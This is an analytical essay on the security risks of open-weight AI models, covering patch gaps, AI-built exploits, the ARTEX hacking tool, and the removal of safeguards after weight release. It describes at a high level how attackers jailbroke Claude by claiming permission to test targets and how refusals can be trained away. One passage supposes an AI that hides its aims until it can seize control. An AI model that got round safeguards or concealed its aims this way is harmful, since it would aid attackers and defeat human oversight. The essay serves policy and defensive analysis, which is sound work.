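A repair also protects nobody until people install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair, because some users are slow to update. But Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a change to its code before the updated browser reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 Firefox repairs that Mozilla had made public but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click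 from the victim. Repairs that Mozilla shipped before such a model existed carried much less of this risk.

Flaws were still being disclosed faster than usual in the autumn. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October" and expects the rise to take a long time to level off. He sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were being brought in to fix the flaws.

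Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that open models were so advanced that restricting access to Mythos no longer mattered. The joint test of Kimi K3 a month later suggests this was premature, since neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 could take full control through any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Mozilla had also used the delay well. The delay helped defenders who had early access and enough staff, and probably did much less for everyone else.

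### Openness behind the frontier

The lag gives defenders time only because the leading models are closed. If Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day, and defenders in the example above would have been exposed for the full seven months instead of two. Publishing the training method without the weights would also have left defenders less time if it helped other developers catch up sooner. With a lag of three months instead of five, they would have been exposed for four months.

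A gradualist might point out that an open frontier lets every defender start at once, including the small projects that Glasswing left out. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't shorten those projects' exposure. A project that has to wait until month 5 for the open model and then needs seven months for repairs is exposed for seven months, the same as if the frontier model had been open from the start. A project that gets access before month 5 is exposed for less time if the frontier is closed. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of open weights, which a closed frontier would also delay.

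The third premise therefore supports releasing models that are some way behind the frontier. The right lag depends on what the model can do. If an open-weight model is only better at translation, defenders may have nothing to repair and there is little reason to wait. If it can build exploits, it should come out only after defenders have made most of the important repairs, which in the example means a lag of at least seven months.

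Nobody currently chooses how long the lag is, because it depends on how quickly Z.ai, Moonshot and others can catch up and on whether they release what they build. If one of them overtook the closed developers and released its weights immediately, defenders would have no time to prepare, no matter how careful Anthropic and OpenAI were with their own models.

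## Whether small harms give warning in time

The second premise of the gradualist argument is that the harms of each step are visible and that society can survive them. If so, governments can wait for real damage before restricting anything, because the first damage will be small. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) argued for waiting, though he calls himself neutral on open weights and doubts that they will last.

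### Why Alexander would wait

Alexander thinks the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet and overreacts once it has, as with 9/11 and COVID. He therefore expects people who campaign for early restrictions to use up their goodwill and probably lose anyway. He would campaign early only against dangers whose first warning would come too late.

He doesn't put hacking in that group. He expects criminals to use open-weight models to break into computers. Either the damage will reach billions of dollars and governments will panic and ban the models, long before the internet becomes unusable, or defenders will protect themselves with AI and nobody will need a ban.

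Bioterrorism scares Alexander more, but most people who have tried it were bad at it. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are hard to use on a large scale. Alexander argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects the government to ban everything once somebody's anthrax letters kill two people instead of one.

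If help from AI doubled an attack's death toll, nobody could tell from two deaths that there would otherwise have been one, and the median attack, which kills no one, would still kill no one. The warning would have to come from other evidence, such as the attacker's saved conversations with a model. Police might find those after an arrest, even if the suspect hadn't released anything yet, so a failed plot could also serve as a warning.

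### The chance of an attempt in the interval

Alexander himself raises the best objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no attempted attacks between the time when AI makes them twice as effective and the time when it makes them a thousand times as effective.

If people make serious attempts independently, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *r* is the average number of attempts per year. For an interval of six months, *r* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.5, so the chance is 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 10%. That leaves about a 90% chance that there would be no attempt in the interval, and therefore no warning.

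Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. The table gives the chance of at least one attempt at higher rates and over longer intervals.

| Average rate of attempts | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| Twice as many | 18% | 33% | 70% |
| Five times as many | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| Ten times as many | 63% | 86% | over 99% |

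AI would have to raise the rate about sevenfold to give an even chance of a warning within six months. There is some evidence of a smaller increase in hacking. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine work to AI. But these groups were already carrying out attacks, and AI lets them do more of the same work. Fear of arrest or a lack of materials may hold back someone who has never tried to make a biological weapon.

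The length of the interval matters just as much, and six months may be too short. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, so AI would have to double an attack's effectiveness every 20 days to get there in six months. If effectiveness instead doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizon, the interval would last about 32 months, and the chance of a warning would be around 42% even at the old rate of attempts. But we don't know that effectiveness would grow at the same pace as the time horizon. Success at attacks with many steps can also rise abruptly, and then most of the nine doublings could come at once.

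An attempt also has to come early enough for the government to respond. If it takes three months to establish what AI contributed and stop further releases, only an attempt in the first half of a six-month interval helps, and the 10% falls to 5%. If investigators also recognise AI's part in only half of all attempts, the figure falls to about 2.5%.

Alexander's reply looks weaker once the delay is included, because attempts would presumably become more frequent as the models' abilities grow. Suppose the rate climbs steadily over the six months, from one attempt every five years to two a year. The chance of at least one attempt is then 42% over the whole period, but only 15% in the first three months.

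His second reply is that hacking alone will be enough to get people's attention. Hacking attempts are frequent, so this avoids the problem of rare events. But it works only if governments treat a wave of hacking as a warning about open models in general, and restrict them before anyone uses one for something worse.

### A ban cannot reach models already released

A warning is more useful if the government can withdraw the model that caused the harm, but open-weight models can "spread irreversibly" (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2025). Even a ban on the day after the first deaths would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

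The ban would also leave people with a more capable model than the one that prompted it, because developers would keep releasing models while the government decided. If abilities double every 3.6 months and a ban takes six months, the last model released before it will be about three times as capable as the one that caused the alarm. If they double every 20 days, it will be about 500 times as capable, and the ban will come too late to stop the dangerous models.

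A developer can still withdraw a closed model after release. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported jailbreak, in which users got past the models' safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline for more than two weeks. Nobody could have taken Kimi K3 offline in this way after Moonshot released its weights.

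The hacking tool ARTEX kept spreading after its developer withdrew it, which shows how little a withdrawal can achieve. ARTEX is an open-source program that directs a language model through a whole break-in, from studying the target to copying its data. It has no weights of its own and works with whichever model the user connects. Its developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after criminals had begun using it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers, and the publicity must have attracted some of the new users.

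The weights of a large model are harder to share and run than a small program. A government could order cloud companies to stop hosting a banned model, which would deter casual criminals but do much less against a foreign state. A tool like ARTEX can also make an old model more dangerous, so the last model released before a ban may still become more capable afterward.

### An AI that avoids giving warning

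Alexander doesn't extend his argument to AI that tries to take control. He compares such an AI to Japan before Pearl Harbor, which hid its plans until it was ready to strike, except that a superintelligence wouldn't misjudge its chances as Japan did. Preparing for it could also take years of research. It is one of the dangers he would spend political capital on in advance.

He may be too pessimistic in expecting no warning. If progress is gradual, weaker AIs will come before the superintelligence, and one of them might try something similar, misjudge its chances and get caught. But developers might respond by training the next model until it stops behaving that way in tests, which could teach it to hide its aims rather than change them. People also can't count on a hostile AI to make its mistakes early.

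Alexander is somewhat reassured that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, he estimates by about six months. If the closed models are aligned, people can use them to get warning of a dangerous open model and prepare before it arrives. But by his own account, nobody has yet learned how to align them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Alexander's essay came out just before a wave of AI-assisted hacking, so the following months are a reasonable test of his argument. He wrote that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and GLM-5.3 already had them by late September.

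Attackers mostly managed without frontier models. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October, according to Vehent's *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026). The attackers had found services that would return a customer's record to anyone who supplied the right identifier, and they used ARTEX to try identifiers in bulk. Vehent, a security engineer, says his profession has been documenting this kind of flaw for twenty years. The attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to an FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Microsoft found that hackers aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX in another campaign, against the software company ConnectWise. They then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

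Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found that none of the weaknesses were new and that basic security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The NCSC gave no figures, but Japan's privacy regulator did. It received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is nearly eight times the spring's daily rate, or more. Not all of the breaches involved AI, and attacks may have risen less than reports did, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

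The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX on 13 November and widened it on 5 December to all similar tools. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the second alert covers attacks on governments and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, but does not name the victims. American spy agencies were probably among them. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reported in November that the CIA and at least two other agencies had lost unclassified data, possibly to hackers using ARTEX, without disruption to critical work.

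So far this supports Alexander. AI made familiar attacks faster and cheaper before it gave ordinary criminals new ones, and the damage was visible and survivable.

Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck found that the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4%. That is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. The count also leaves out much of what happened in the autumn. The South Korean attackers abused faults in the banks' own services, which public lists of flaws in software products don't normally include.

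### Whether open models were to blame

A harm can serve as a warning about open weights only if people can trace it to open weights. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, quotes the FBI's finding that Chinese models were the most common in the ARTEX systems it analysed. DeepSeek's Flash models, which have open weights, came first by a wide margin. The FBI attributed this to their abilities, low price and lack of visible safeguards. Vehent also names DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the main model, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in supporting roles.

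Attackers who use an open-weight model don't necessarily run it themselves. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through an API, and neither the FBI's analysis nor Vehent's account shows how often the attackers used a hosted copy. Amazon found that some groups did rely on hosted models, using ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services and then using those keys to power the search for more. A hosting company could have cut those groups off, but not the hackers linked to China whom Google has seen installing open-weight models on computers they had broken into.

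Attackers used closed models as well. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports the security firm's finding that four groups active between May and August mostly used versions of Claude. They often got past the safeguards by telling the model that they had permission to test the target's security. The NCSC also mentioned illegal resellers of API access alongside cheap open models. One can say at most that open models were the usual choice for ARTEX attacks, and the attacks might have continued without them.

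Investigators learned even this much partly because the attackers were careless. All four groups had left their servers open to anyone who looked. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a later campaign that targeted more than 200 organisations, and its operators also left their servers open. ARTEX, which they used, sometimes puts its own name in the traffic it sends. The NCSC warned that later tools might be much harder to detect. No company monitors hackers who run a model privately, so investigators depend on mistakes like these.

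People can also see warnings that aren't there. In mid-November, within days of the FBI's first alert, Microsoft 365 failed, US aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours, and customers of several large banks had trouble. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence that ARTEX caused any of these disruptions.

### What governments did

By early December the attacks had led to much advice but no ban on open weights. The FBI told organisations to isolate compromised systems automatically, and the NCSC told them to get the basics right. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found in mid-October that the US government was relying on support for American open models and limits on official purchases. None of the main bills on frontier AI had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

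On 19 October the US government published an order that removes DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies, but the order was not a response to the attacks. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates it to late July, before the South Korean breaches. Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, reports that the government's reason was that the products might send sensitive data to China. The order does not make it harder for hackers to download DeepSeek's weights.

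The US government had moved faster before the attacks than after them. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine their strongest models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Worries about Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the order. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that by July officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest closed models, although the White House denied that it approved companies' releases.

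This fits badly with Alexander's view of politics. Officials acted on what a model could do in tests, before anybody had used it in a disaster, and then did little about open weights when real attacks came. Perhaps they found it easier to pressure a few American companies than developers in China. Alexander could answer that the autumn's damage was far below the billions of dollars he had in mind, and that a few months is little time for a new policy. That is fair, but it means the warning has to be bigger than his example of two deaths suggests, at least when the harm is hacking.

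He also writes as if the government that suffers the disaster could impose the ban. The victims in the autumn were in South Korea, Japan, Europe and the Americas, while most of the best open-weight models come from China. A panicking government in Seoul or Washington could forbid its own companies to use or host these models, but it couldn't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing new ones.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two closed models have now solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute has built, which contains no deliberately planted flaw. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security patches within hours. If open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, as they did in the summer, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability by about the middle of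 2027.

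## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

A developer can build safeguards into a model before publishing its weights, but much of the protection on a closed model comes from what the developer does while running it. Anthropic trains its closed model Claude Fable 5 to refuse some requests, screens requests and answers with *classifiers* (separate AI systems), limits who gets access, and later checks how people have used the model. If Anthropic released the weights, only the refusal training would go with them.

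| Safeguard | What it does | After somebody downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Block dangerous requests or answers | Work only if the new operator chooses to run them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Spot suspicious users and cut them off | Stop, because the developer can't see what anyone does |
| Withdrawal | Takes a dangerous model offline | Has no effect on existing copies |
| Trained refusals | Make the model itself decline | Remain until somebody trains them away |
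| Missing knowledge | Leaves the model unable to help | Remains until somebody supplies the knowledge |

According to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A company that hosts the model can also add its own filter, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French developer Mistral. But an attacker who runs the model privately will leave the filter out.

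### How often open models refuse

In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the weights on its own servers without extra filters, as a private user might. It gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking for clearly malicious or unauthorised purposes, and tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks to get past the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the jailbreak that worked best, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

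But GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had up to 300 messages to build a working exploit. These tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and security professionals write exploits too, so the model had little basis for refusing.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Some of the gap with the American models may come from filters, because CAISI tested those models with their developers' external safeguards switched on. The test measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

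The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Unlike CAISI's requests, SaferAI's tasks may not have stated a malicious purpose, which would explain why GLM-5.2 refused so much in CAISI's evaluation and never in SaferAI's.

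GLM-5.3 doesn't seem much better protected. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and the difference may again partly reflect filters that downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 lack.

People who have the weights can train the refusals away instead of searching for a prompt that gets around them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Frequent refusals may stop a casual user, but a high refusal rate is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

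### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can remove its refusals and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

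After the researchers trained the refusals away, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then made one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking. They compared both with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

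The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 with web access. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The released model hadn't refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals didn't help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many failures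 might not matter to someone searching public code for flaws, but they would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the model.

This kind of test suits an open release because it measures the model an attacker could end up with. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues admit that they used limited training data and basic tools, so an attacker with better data and tools might make the model more capable. The reassuring result also depended on gpt-oss being fairly weak. It failed at long tasks, which models have since become much better at, and GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without any harmful training. The same study on a model from late 2026 could easily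 produce a different result.

OpenAI also relied on *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small additions can still add up to a dangerous model. If every release is 10% more capable than the best open model before it, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as capable as the starting model.

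### Making protection harder to remove

A model that has learned to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so more training can bring that knowledge out again. Some researchers have therefore tried to disrupt the knowledge itself. In *circuit breaking*, they train the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity, while its response to ordinary text stays the same. They can also simulate attacks during training by altering the model's internal activity to push it towards harmful answers, and teach it to resist.

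So far these methods haven't lasted. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write that attackers could consistently undo them with at most a few hundred steps of further training (rounds of adjustments to the weights). In their own experiments, circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the further training used harmless text, so a company could remove the protection by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. They didn't test a method called TAR because it was expensive and earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent.

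### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model's weights by filtering its training text, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. A program searched every document for terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

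They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text. On the harder of their two main tests of weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. The protection largely held through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier methods had withstood less than a tenth as much. But each of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two chips, so it was far weaker than the million-dollar attack OpenAI had imagined.

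The paper's results don't support a claim as strong as that of Stephen Casper, one of its lead authors, who said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" (quoted in University of Oxford, 2025). When the researchers gave filtered models a passage that contained the answer to a question, the models used it well. Circuit breaking made them worse at using it, so the two defences worked better together. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

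O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is true of a single fact in a clear document, but less convincing when the information is scattered across many technical papers, because a model can search them faster than a novice and explain what they mean. In OpenAI's study, web access was one of the two main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology.

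Removing only part of the material may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without this reduction. If a fact appears in many documents, a model can learn it from the half that remains.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who study diseases to cure them. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but training two frontier models would be extremely expensive.

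### Knowledge in a removable module

The company AE Studio worked with Anthropic on a method called GRAM, which gets both versions from a single training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). For each dangerous subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra weights, or *module*, to every layer of the model. When the model reads a text about virology during training, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next word, but training mainly adjusts the module and may leave the general weights unchanged. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete before release or leave in for a laboratory it trusts.

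The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist computer code. Deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as never training on the subject, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Further training on dangerous text restored about as little of the knowledge as it did in a model whose original training data had been filtered. A method for making a finished model forget a subject had only hidden the knowledge, and further training brought nearly all of it back.

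GRAM may also work better than filtering when data is badly labelled. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training text, filtering let the unlabelled dangerous documents through, and the model learned from them. GRAM trained on these documents with all its modules switched on, and the relevant module still absorbed much of the dangerous knowledge.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights. Deleting the virology module weakened larger models more, relative to ordinary models of the same size. But a large model without its module still predicted virology text better than a small one did. The risk of misuse depends on how much the model can still do, so the relative measure may make the method look safer than it is.

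Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes other limits. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, but didn't test whether the models could help someone carry out a real task. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. Some dangerous abilities may also be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them.

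Hacking ability probably grows with general skill. If gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it managed long tasks badly, then a model that gets better at ordinary programming and planning will also get better at hacking, even if it never reads a hacking manual. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training looks more promising for biology, where an attacker needs particular facts and techniques, though a more capable model might work out some of what is missing. The title of a LessWrong post, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises this problem for future models that keep learning after release.

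### Jailbreaks and theft of closed models

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that closed models' safeguards also fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hackers who told Claude they had permission to test their targets didn't need access to its weights either.

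Stricter filters stop more attacks but also block more honest users. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. Anthropic also blocks *penetration testing*, in which security professionals attack a system at its owner's request, because the model can't tell who has permission. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, used GLM-5.2 during an attack after a commercial model refused to help.

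Someone who stole a closed model's weights would also escape the developer's filters, monitoring and bans. The stolen model might be more dangerous than one built for open release, because a developer that relies on filters has less reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights. But unless the thief publishes the files, a theft gives the model to only one group, which needs powerful machines to run it, while an open release gives it to everyone at once.

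A developer that keeps the weights to itself can detect misuse, repair the safeguards and withdraw the model. If people find a new jailbreak every 30 days and the developer takes five days to notice and block each one, a jailbreak works about a sixth of the time. If repairs take longer than 30 days, at least one jailbreak always works, and FAR.AI's results suggest that some companies may be in this position. The developer can still ban the accounts that use it, although a banned attacker may come back through a reseller. But someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model can use that copy indefinitely.

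Withdrawing a model doesn't always prevent much harm, because attackers can sometimes get the same help elsewhere. After Fable 5 went offline in June 2026 and customers lost access, Anthropic tested the reported jailbreak on other models. Many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

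Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, based on how far they take attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to find and use. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe when the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Open-weight models lower the score in the same way, because blocking Fable 5 from building a certain kind of exploit protects hardly anyone once people can download another model that builds it.

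## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

The fifth premise of the gradualist argument is that sharing helps safety and defence at least as much as it helps people do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted this for published research, and a released model can be more dangerous than a paper because it does some of the work itself. The July 2026 industry letter defending open weights claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

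### What a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm that the release adds. It excludes harm that would have happened anyway, since criminals broke into computers long before anybody could download a language model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst starts by naming the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. The second and third steps are to work out how much of this harm would happen anyway and which defences already exist. The analyst needs those answers before the fourth step, which is to look for evidence of what open models add. The fifth is to judge how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the same models, and the sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

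Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They then applied the same steps to the use of AI to find software flaws. The table compares their answers from February 2024 with those one might give for GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that can build complete exploits.

| Step | Finding flaws, February 2024 | Building exploits with GLM-5.3, late 2026 |
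|---|---|---|
| Threat | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state group automates the search for flaws | The same people have a downloaded model turn flaws into working attacks |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automatic search tools and free break-in kits | They also have closed models, through jailbreaks or illegal resellers |
| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | Also early access to stronger closed models, for selected defenders |
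| What open models add | No known case of successful malicious use | Exploits built without an expert, on a machine that no developer monitors |
| New defences | Models that search code and watch for break-ins | Better versions of the same, if defenders can get and use them |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them | Many defenders have no better model than the one attackers can download |

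Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They said this depended on the assumptions in the last row, which have held up only in part. Mozilla had a better model than the attackers for several months in 2026, but most organisations didn't.

The same steps can also count against a release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image generators, which people had already used to make large numbers of fake sexual pictures of real people. Open models made this much easier than Photoshop had, and anyone trying to stop it could do little about the copies already in circulation.

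Even a correct estimate of marginal risk isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and covers only the dangers somebody has thought of.

### How the baseline moves

The answer also depends heavily on what an analyst compares the new model with. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on the Chrome browser.

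| Compared with | Its score | Difference for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June | 24.4% | +30.0 points |
| Kimi K3, an open model from July | 32.2% | +22.2 points |
| Claude Mythos 5, a closed model | 78.0% | −23.6 points |

GLM-5.3 added a great deal for most criminals because they couldn't use Mythos 5. A defender of the release could overlook this by comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 and saying that it added nothing new to the world. Kapoor and colleagues recommend comparing an open release with a closed one as it works in practice, including the ways people get past its safeguards. GLM-5.3 should therefore be compared with what an attacker could get out of Mythos 5, or the weaker public models related to it, before the developer noticed.

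Comparing a new model with the last open model has a different fault, which is that the small additions Wallace and colleagues warned about can build up without any developer being responsible for much of the change. If another company now released an open model that scored 56%, it would score less than two points higher than the best model people could already download. Its developer could truthfully call the marginal risk tiny, although attackers would have a tool more than twice as good as the best one available in June.

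The problem is worse when two companies release equally capable models in the same week. If only one model were withheld, attackers would use the other, so each release has a marginal risk of zero even though the two together account for the whole increase in risk. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. He may well be right about what one country can achieve alone, but that doesn't show the releases are harmless, because attackers would have neither model if every developer held back.

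One remedy is to compare every new model with the tools available on a fixed date, and to add up the effect of all releases since then. The analyst would also have to count improvements in defence. If companies repair their software faster than open models improve at attacking it, total risk can fall even while the models' test scores rise.

### What decides who gains

The *offence-defence balance* of a capability is whether it helps attackers or defenders more once many people have it. An attacker needs only one way into a network, while the network's owner has to close all of them. This seems to favour attackers, but the owner can look for weaknesses before attackers do, and can do so repeatedly.

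Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and each search with an AI model has a 50% chance of finding each one. If defenders repair the flaws they find, about ten remain after the first round. The chance that any flaw remains is about 47% after five rounds and about 2% after ten. By then, an attacker with the same model would probably find nothing, however long they searched.

Some people expect AI to favour defenders in the end, roughly because a program with few flaws to begin with gives attackers little to find, however good their models are. Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company has begun training its models to write code with far fewer flaws than human-written code. He also expects them to prove mathematically that some programs are secure.

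The calculation assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding a flaw, but a model may miss the same flaw every time. That flaw stays in the program until someone searches with a better model. If the attacker gets the better model first, the ten rounds of searching will not have protected the program from that flaw.

It also assumes that somebody fixes every flaw the search turns up. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while a defender still has to write a patch and get people to install it.

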